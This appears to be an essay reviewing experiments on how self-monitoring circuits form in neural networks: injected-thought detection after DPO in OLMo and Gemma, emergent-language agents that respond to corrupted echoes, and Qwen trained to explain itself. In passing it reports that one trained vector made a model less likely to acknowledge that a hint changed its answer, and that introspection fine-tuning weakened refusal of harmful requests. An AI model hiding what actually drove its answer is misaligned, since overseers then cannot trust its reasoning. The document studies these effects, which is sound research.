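To test whether a circuit was selected for self-monitoring, researchers need two models that differ only in whether information about the network's own state helps lower the loss. Training one network to give warnings when it lacks an answer and another to give none would not be enough, because the two would also differ in how often they gave warnings during training.

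A fairer design trains a network on labels that are right for a different network. Suppose researchers invent 4,000 people and mention every name equally often in the training text, so that all the names are equally familiar. For each of two networks, they independently pick 2,000 of these people at random and include their birthplaces in that network's text. Knowing which birthplaces one network has learned then doesn't help predict which ones the other has learned.

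They then save a checkpoint of each network and continue training from it in two ways:

- **Own labels.** The network learns to warn when a question concerns someone whose birthplace was missing from its own text.
- **Borrowed labels.** The network learns to give the warnings that would be right for the other network.

Neither run teaches the networks any more birthplaces. Each network trains once on its own labels and once on the other network's, so each set of labels is used in both roles, with the same questions and the same number of warnings. The researchers train on half of the people and test on the other half, because a network could simply memorise who gets a warning.

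With borrowed labels, a network's own knowledge predicts the right response only half the time, so its loss on new people can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69 per question. With its own labels, a circuit that detects whether the network can retrieve a birthplace could bring the loss close to zero. If such a circuit forms in the own-label runs but not in the borrowed-label runs, across several pairs of networks with different seeds, then it formed because detecting this lowers the loss. If it forms in both, or is already present at the checkpoint, something else caused it to form. Clamping the circuit in a further own-label run would show whether another circuit can take its place.

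The match would still be imperfect, because own labels are easier to learn, so their gradients shrink sooner, and a network with borrowed labels may use more of its weights for memorising. A positive result would also apply only to this pressure in these networks. Testing whether a similar pressure produced the gates in Gemma3-27B would require repeating part of Gemma's training without that pressure.

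Testing what maintains a working monitor requires a separate comparison. One run would leave the warning questions out of the loss and carry on training on other text, while a matched run would keep them. If the monitor fades faster in the run without the questions, they were maintaining it. Switching the network to borrowed labels would be a worse test because it would penalise the monitor for being wrong half the time, which is the same flaw as in Hapax.

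## Experiments on where self-monitoring circuits come from

Three sets of experiments come closest to comparing training runs that differ only in whether training favors self-monitoring. The first varies the training that gives a language model the ability to detect injected thoughts. The second trains small agents from random weights until they can detect when their own messages go wrong. The third trains language models to report on themselves, so the researchers know in advance which outputs they are rewarding.

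### Injection detection appears after preference training

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which traced the detection circuit in Gemma3-27B, also compares training stages in another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B. The model's developers published a checkpoint after each of four stages: pretraining on text, supervised fine-tuning on good answers, preference optimisation with DPO, and reinforcement learning.

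Macar and colleagues gave each checkpoint the injection test with 50 concepts. The first two checkpoints often reported an injected thought whether or not one had been injected. After DPO, false alarms fell to about zero, and the model still detected some injections.

A training stage changes many things at once, so the researchers then did their own short training runs. They mostly started from the supervised checkpoint and trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) on 5,000 preference pairs. The score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points, so a model that can't tell injected trials from normal ones scores zero.

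| Training | Detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Developers' supervised checkpoint | −11.5 |
| Developers' DPO checkpoint | +9.8 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 |
| A different contrastive loss | +14.3 |
| DPO applied directly to the pretrained model | +8.4 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers shuffled | +0.6 |
| Supervised training on preferred answers | −13.5 |
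| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | −15.6 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers reversed | −21.8 |

The shuffled run is the most useful control. It uses the same loss and text as standard DPO, but swaps the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs. This removes only the direction of the preference, and the ability did not appear. So the ability depends on which answers training rewarded, not just on seeing the answers in pairs.

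A model can get a negative score without detecting any injections if the injections make some of its answers incoherent. The language model that judged the answers counted incoherent ones as failures to detect, and the models with negative scores often gave false alarms, so incoherent answers could push the detection rate below the false-alarm rate. A negative score therefore probably doesn't mean that a model detects injections and denies them.

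The positive scores are modest too. After standard DPO, the model both reported a thought and named the right concept in only 7% of injected trials. The result also depends on β, a setting that at larger values makes the loss level off sooner, so training changes the model less. Standard DPO scored +14.4 with β at 0.1, but +5.8 at 0.01 and −0.3 at 0.5.

### What a contrastive loss rewards

DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy, the reference model. For each pair of answers, it measures how much the log-probability of each answer has changed since training began:

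loss = −log σ(β × (change for preferred answer − change for rejected answer))

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start both changes are zero, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred answer's log-probability has risen by 2, and the rejected answer's has fallen by 1. The difference is 3, and the loss is about 0.55. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected answer's by 4.

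DPO trains only on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, so anything they share cancels out. If both begin with the same sentence, DPO does not train the model to make that sentence more or less likely. Supervised training on the preferred answer would make it more likely, along with the rest of the answer.

This suggests why supervised training failed. Preferred answers usually go along with what the user asks, so copying them may teach a model to play along with a question about injected thoughts. To learn when not to play along, the model may also need examples of bad answers that training makes less likely. This is only one reading of the table, and Macar and colleagues did not identify the mechanism.

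To find out which pairs were responsible, they also sorted the data into eight domains, such as code, mathematics, safety and multilingual text. When they left out any one domain, the score was still between +8.3 and +14.2. When they trained on a single domain, it ranged from +3.8 (safety, with a margin of error of 2.7) to +14.9 (multilingual text). So no domain was necessary, and each had some effect on its own, though the effect of safety data was barely clear of the margin of error.

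One interpretation is that almost any consistent preference is enough. Another is that a particular kind of pair matters and occurs in all eight domains. For example, an answer that makes a false claim can lose to a more careful one in mathematics as easily as in history. Sorting the examples by subject can't separate these explanations, because the relevant difference may be in how the two answers in a pair relate to each other.

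### Could training have selected it for detecting injections?

Training can have selected the circuit for detecting injections only if some training example contained an injected vector.

In the short runs, detecting injected concepts almost certainly never lowered the loss, so training can't have selected the circuit for it. The researchers injected concepts only when they tested the models. The 5,000 training pairs were ordinary text, sampled at random from OLMo's public preference data, and the training procedure added no vectors to the model's activity. It also used no dropout, which randomly silences some activity during training and might have served as a crude substitute for injection.

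The absence of injections from training rules out "detecting injected vectors" as the selected effect, but not a broader effect that includes it. Training might have selected a circuit for noticing activity that doesn't fit the text, and an injection would be a new case of such activity. Similarly, an immune cell that attacks a virus none of its ancestors encountered is still doing what it was selected to do, because selection favoured attacking foreign particles in general.

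Some evidence suggests that ordinary training works against reports of this kind. Assistants learn to deny having thoughts or feelings, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this denial also suppresses detection. When they removed a direction in Gemma's activity associated with refusing requests, detection at a low injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

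Five finished models then received a little more DPO training, on about 1,000 pairs whose preferred answers affirmed having inner states or something that plays the same role. Pairs affirming something that plays the same role made all five models better at telling injected trials from normal ones. Pairs that rewarded emotional language mainly produced false alarms, and pairs that rewarded hedging had no effect. If the original training had selected for accurate reports of injections, it would be strange for training that pushed self-description in the opposite direction to improve those reports so much.

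### The by-product hypothesis

More plausibly, preference training selected the gates, the features that push Gemma towards "No", because they helped it decline false or unsupported claims. An injection quietens the gates, so detection would be a by-product. These experiments do not test this hypothesis directly.

Several findings fit this explanation. The gates respond to text that leads up to "no", and OLMo's false alarms disappeared at the stage where training first penalized bad answers. The short DPO runs also made only 625 small updates, which is little time to build an elaborate detector but might be enough to adjust parts the model already had.

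The weak result for safety data fits the hypothesis poorly, since such data might be expected to contain many answers that decline something. However, declining a dangerous request differs from declining to assert a falsehood, and the gates kept working after the researchers removed the refusal direction.

A more detailed version would also explain why anything can suppress the gates. To answer questions like "Does this passage mention granite?", a network could answer "no" by default and have evidence of granite override it. Training would then have selected both the default and the override. An injected granite vector would act like evidence of granite, so the override would switch off the "no" even though the question was about tampering.

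The main weakness in the case is that the stage comparison measured behaviour in OLMo, while the gates were found in Gemma. The appendices address this only partly. When Macar and colleagues applied DPO to the pretrained version of Gemma, its score rose from −2.7 to at most +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's finished model. This rise is less than a fifth of the difference between the pretrained and finished models, so most of Gemma's ability came from something in Google's training that the short run did not reproduce.

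They also compared the gates in the pretrained and finished versions of Gemma. The gates' tendency to become less active during an injection was much weaker in the pretrained version. However, they analyzed both versions with transcoders that fit the finished one, and these may describe the pretrained version less well. Ablating single layers of the pretrained version had no clear effect on detection, but that version reported a thought in about 40% of trials with or without an injection, so there was no real detection for ablation to remove.

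OLMo would be the best place to test the hypothesis, because its preference data and its checkpoints from before and after DPO are public. Researchers would first have to find out whether OLMo has gates at all, which means training transcoders for it. They could then repeat the DPO stage, save checkpoints along the way, and run two tests:

- **Stop the gates from going quiet.** At a checkpoint midway through the stage, hold the gates at their resting activity and measure the loss on new preference pairs. If the loss doesn't change, quietening them was useless in training. If it rises, the pairs on which it rises show what the quietening was good for.
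- **Remove the suspected pressure.** Leave out the pairs in which the preferred answer declines to make a claim that the rejected answer makes, and compare this with leaving out equally many other pairs. The hypothesis predicts weaker gates and poorer discrimination in the first case.

The first test would also distinguish between the two versions of the hypothesis. In the simpler version, only the default "no" was useful, while in the more detailed one, it was also useful to let evidence override that default.

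### Two agents and an echo

Human text is full of talk about thoughts and mistakes, so it is hard to tell what a language model learned from experience and what it copied. Wu and Xiao (2026) avoid this problem in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* by training pairs of small networks without any human language.

Each agent has a private state, 0, 1 or 2, and sees it only at the first of ten steps. At every step it must choose one number that depends on its own state and another that depends on its partner's:

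correct number = (state + the agent's own context + step), divided by 3, keeping the remainder

If the partner's state is 2, the agent's context is 4 and the step is 3, the total is 9 and the correct number is 0. An agent can't see its partner's state, so the two have to exchange messages. At each step an agent can send one of six tokens, which have no meaning at first, or a seventh that means silence. The agents share the reward for correct choices, but each receives a small penalty whenever it sends one of the six tokens.

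The agent gets an echo of each token one step after sending it. The channel has a one in four chance of replacing the token with a random one, and during training the partner receives the replacement too. An echo that differs from the intended token therefore means that the partner has the wrong message.

In ten training runs with this echo, the agents became more likely to speak after a wrong echo, which is self-monitoring in the broad sense. Agents trained from the same ten random seeds without the echo communicated almost as well but never developed this response.

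It might still be a reaction to any extra input. Wu and Xiao therefore trained two more sets of agents. In the *yoked* runs, the feedback was a token that the same agent had sent at the same step of a different game, so it had the same statistics as a real echo but carried no information about the current game. In the *broadcast* runs, each agent received both agents' tokens in random order, with nothing to mark which was its own.

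The researchers then changed one token in the feedback at step 2 and measured how much more likely the agent became to speak at the next step. The figures are in percentage points:

| Feedback during training | Runs | Gain in accuracy about the partner from communicating | Extra speaking after a change to own token | Extra speaking after a change to partner's token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own echo | 10 | 54.2 | 23.1 | −0.1 |
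| None | 10 | 52.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Yoked | 10 | 52.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Broadcast | 5 | 52.2 | 23.5 | 7.0 |

Before seeing the yoked result, Wu and Xiao had decided to conclude that the circuit had failed to form if the response was no more than a fifth of normal and the response to the agent's own token did not consistently exceed the response to its partner's. The measured response was less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Changing the yoked token hardly affected the agents' internal activity, so they had apparently learned to ignore an input that contained no useful information.

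In the broadcast runs, the agents had to learn which token was their own. They mostly did, but they sometimes also responded to changes in the partner's token.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They changed the token that the channel transmitted in one test and only the echo in another, and speaking rose by 14.1 points in both. They conclude that the agent compares the echo with what it *meant* to send. That conclusion is right, but the equal increases add little support for it, because the agent receives the same information at that moment in both tests. The echo is its only evidence of what the channel transmitted.

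### Did the circuit form because repair earned reward?

If so, the message that an agent sends after a wrong echo should help its partner. To measure this, Wu and Xiao forced an error and let the agent respond, but replaced the response with silence or with a token from another game before it reached the partner. Any message might help a little, so they subtracted the benefit of a message sent at the same step after a correct echo:

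repair value = (partner's accuracy with the real message − accuracy with the substitute, after an error) − (the same difference without an error)

These are the results with a token from another game as the substitute, again in percentage points:

| Step of the error | Extra speaking | Repair value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.1 (could be zero) |

A correction is most helpful when the partner knows little about the agent's state. By step 3 the partner has usually worked out that state from earlier messages, so a correction helps little and the agents rarely send one.

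A rough calculation suggests that speaking up gained much more reward than it lost. For an error at step 2, the real message raised the shared reward by about 0.04 per step over the six steps it could affect, or about 0.24 in total. The penalty for speaking was at most 0.025, and the agents spoke about 16 percentage points more often, so the extra penalty averaged about 0.004.

Wu and Xiao also found that runs with stronger responses had higher repair values (a correlation of 0.89). Part of this correlation is automatic, because an agent that stays silent after an error can't send a helpful message and so must have a low repair value. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that usefulness shaped the circuit than it seems. The same problem affects the comparison between steps.

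The repair value was also positive for agents that had not developed the response. At the training noise level, it was 11.1 points with an echo, 6.1 in the yoked runs and 5.8 without feedback. About half the benefit with an echo therefore comes from the ordinary value of later messages.

The agents' messages are also odd. When they spoke after the channel had changed their token, they repeated the wrong token 39% of the time and sent the original only 5% of the time. Their partners still did better on average, so the response is not simply repetition. Perhaps a token's meaning depends on the one before it.

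In another variant, an agent's state sometimes changed partway through the game, after it had sent messages about the old one. Without a wrong echo, a change of state made the agent 52 percentage points more likely to speak. When a wrong echo coincided with a change of state, the agent almost always sent the token it would have sent without the wrong echo. This rules out a fixed reflex of repeating either the old message or the echo. The variant adds little evidence for monitoring, because a wrong echo raised the rate of speaking after a change of state only from 90.7% to 91.4%.

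The circuit very probably formed because repair earned reward. The agents started from random weights, speaking was penalized, and the response appeared only when the feedback carried information that could improve the shared score. But Wu and Xiao changed whether the agents could monitor their messages and used the same reward in every condition, so they did not test the effect of changing whether monitoring was rewarded.

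The missing training run would still echo the agent's messages back to it but give it nothing to gain from repair. For example, the channel could corrupt the echo but always deliver the intended token to the partner. A corrupted echo would still differ from what the agent meant to send, but reporting the mismatch would not improve the outcome. If the response to mismatches formed anyway, reward for repair could not be the reason.

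The same run would help show what the circuit was selected to detect. In the original training, the partner had the wrong message whenever the agent's message came out wrong, and only then. The circuit could therefore have been monitoring the agent's own output or doing something closer to tracking what the partner knows. If the response disappears when errors no longer reach the partner, the circuit was selected for correcting the partner, which it did by detecting the mismatch.

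Comparing checkpoints would further test whether the response was selected for repair. Training introduced channel errors only after the agents had learned to communicate, at least 16,000 updates into a run of 60,000. A response selected for repair should be absent before that point and grow as errors become common.

### Training models to report on themselves

When researchers train a model to report injections, they know that such reports lowered the loss. A method for finding what a circuit was selected for should give the right answer on these models, so they can serve as positive controls.

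Macar and colleagues describe one such case, from *Steering Awareness* (2026) by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa. With light fine-tuning, the best results were 95.5% accuracy at detecting injections and 71.2% at naming the concept, on concepts absent from the training data and with no false alarms. Training also made the models worse at refusing harmful requests. A good method should be able to separate this kind of side effect from the effect that training rewarded.

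Macar and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale when they trained the fixed vector that raises detection in Gemma. They used 8,000 examples, half with an injection and half without, and didn't change the model's other weights. With the vector in place, the main gate became less active and features in the last few layers mattered more. So different mechanisms can produce much the same behaviour in the model, and knowing why the trained mechanism exists does not explain the origin of the existing one.

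Even when the training reward is known, it can be unclear which effects training selected for. With the vector, the model wrote answers about half as long on two sets of exam questions. On one of the sets, it was also less likely to acknowledge in its written reasoning that a hint had changed its answer (21.5% of the time, down from 37.5%). The shorter answers could be a by-product, but training may have rewarded brevity directly, since every target in the training data was a single short sentence, such as "No, I do not detect an injected thought."

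To use these models as controls, researchers would have to save checkpoints during training and run the same tests they would run on a circuit of unknown origin. The joint test, for instance, should show that injected trials strengthened the circuit and that performance on those trials drops most when the circuit is removed. If the test identified other examples instead, we would have reason to distrust its results on Gemma's gates.

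### Explanations that follow behaviour

The most informative of these controls involves labels that went out of date. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B to explain how parts of its input affect its answers. In one task, a multiple-choice question includes the text "Hint: A", and the model has to describe how its answer would change without the hint.

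The researchers worked out the correct explanations from the model's behaviour before this training and never updated them. A second loss term kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones, but they still drifted somewhat, so some of the explanations no longer described the model.

The model's explanations on new questions fitted its current behaviour better than its former behaviour, even though its training labels described the former. Where the two differed, the explanations matched current behaviour 79% of the time in the hint task, 82% when the model judged people's conduct in online stories, and 63% when it decided whether to refuse a request.

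The explanations also reflected changes caused by other training. While the explanation training continued, Guo and colleagues taught the model to answer nonsense questions about which it could have had no prior opinion, but gave it no explanations for them. The model still described its own behaviour correctly for 90.5% of these questions, and for 79.8% of nonsense questions that were not in its training data.

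Without the term that kept the model's ordinary answers from changing, the result reversed, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain itself only if the labels agree with its current behaviour often enough during training. To test this, they generated new labels at every step and controlled how many matched that behaviour. When at least 70% matched, the model learned to explain itself. At 60% or less, its explanations fitted both the original and the current model poorly.

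This is good evidence about selection, because the researchers varied how much self-description was rewarded, and the ability appeared and disappeared accordingly. The experiment resembles the proposed comparison of own and borrowed labels, but with many intermediate levels.

Guo and colleagues also used labels from another model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose correct explanations agree with Qwen's in only 53% of cases. A model trained entirely on these labels still explained itself better than it explained Llama, though its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple threshold of 70% agreement. Random errors may do more harm than the consistent labels of a similar model. Guo and colleagues mention that varying the learning rate also produced evidence that agreement is not the whole explanation.

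A network trained on Llama's labels can learn to describe itself because reusing the machinery that produces its own answers gets many of the labels right. An accurate model of Llama would fit the labels better, but the network would have to build it, whereas it already contains the machinery for its own answers. Patching experiments support this idea. In the model that had learned to explain its current behaviour, copying activity that changed an answer usually changed the explanation in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the second loss term.

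If this is right, the network makes reports because of the labels, but a pressure towards simplicity or ease of learning helped determine how it makes them. This could be tested by training the network on more of Llama's labels. Learning theory suggests that, with enough of them, a better fit should outweigh simplicity and the network should switch to describing Llama.

Self-reports can also arise without any training on reports. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to begin or continue its answers to 500 prompts with arbitrary words. The model then did better on questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", although it had not been trained on them. This ability seems to be a by-product of learning the words. It may not involve much self-knowledge, though, because the researchers limited the model's answers to the 50 trained words, and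 it could often have answered correctly just by giving the word that went with the prompt.

### The five histories compared

The five possible histories of a circuit fare differently in the three main cases:

| History | Injection detection | Wrong-echo response | Trained self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for the effect | Ruled out for injections as such | Probable, but no run removed only the reward for repair | Well supported, since it depends on how often self-description matches the labels |
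| Selected for a correlated effect | Possible, for example noticing activity that doesn't fit the text | Possible, since a wrong echo always meant a misinformed partner | Possible with fixed labels, which also describe the earlier model |
| By-product of another circuit | The leading hypothesis | Unlikely, since agents communicate well without it | Unlikely here, though it may explain the first-word answers |
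| Kept by a simplicity pressure | Untested | Untested | May explain why reports reuse the machinery behind the answers |
| Left over | Possible for some parts, but not for the whole ability | Ruled out, since the same seeds without an echo don't produce it | Unlikely, since the same starting model without the second loss term didn't develop it |

For injection detection, different parts of the circuit may belong in different rows, which a single answer for the whole circuit would hide. During pretraining, Gemma probably learned to recognise text about geology because that helps to predict such text. The evidence carrier for geological terms could be left over from that stage, while the gates it acts on could have developed later.

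All three cases mainly concern formation. Continuing to train the echo agents with a perfect channel, to see whether the response fades, would be a poor test of persistence. With no wrong echoes, the response would never occur, so it wouldn't hurt performance and training would put little pressure on the network to remove it. It could survive for a long time without doing anything useful.

A better test would take trained agents and continue to corrupt their echoes while delivering every intended token to the partner. Each unnecessary correction would then only disadvantage the agent. If the response faded under these conditions but survived in a matched run where errors still reached the partner, the reward for repair had been maintaining it.
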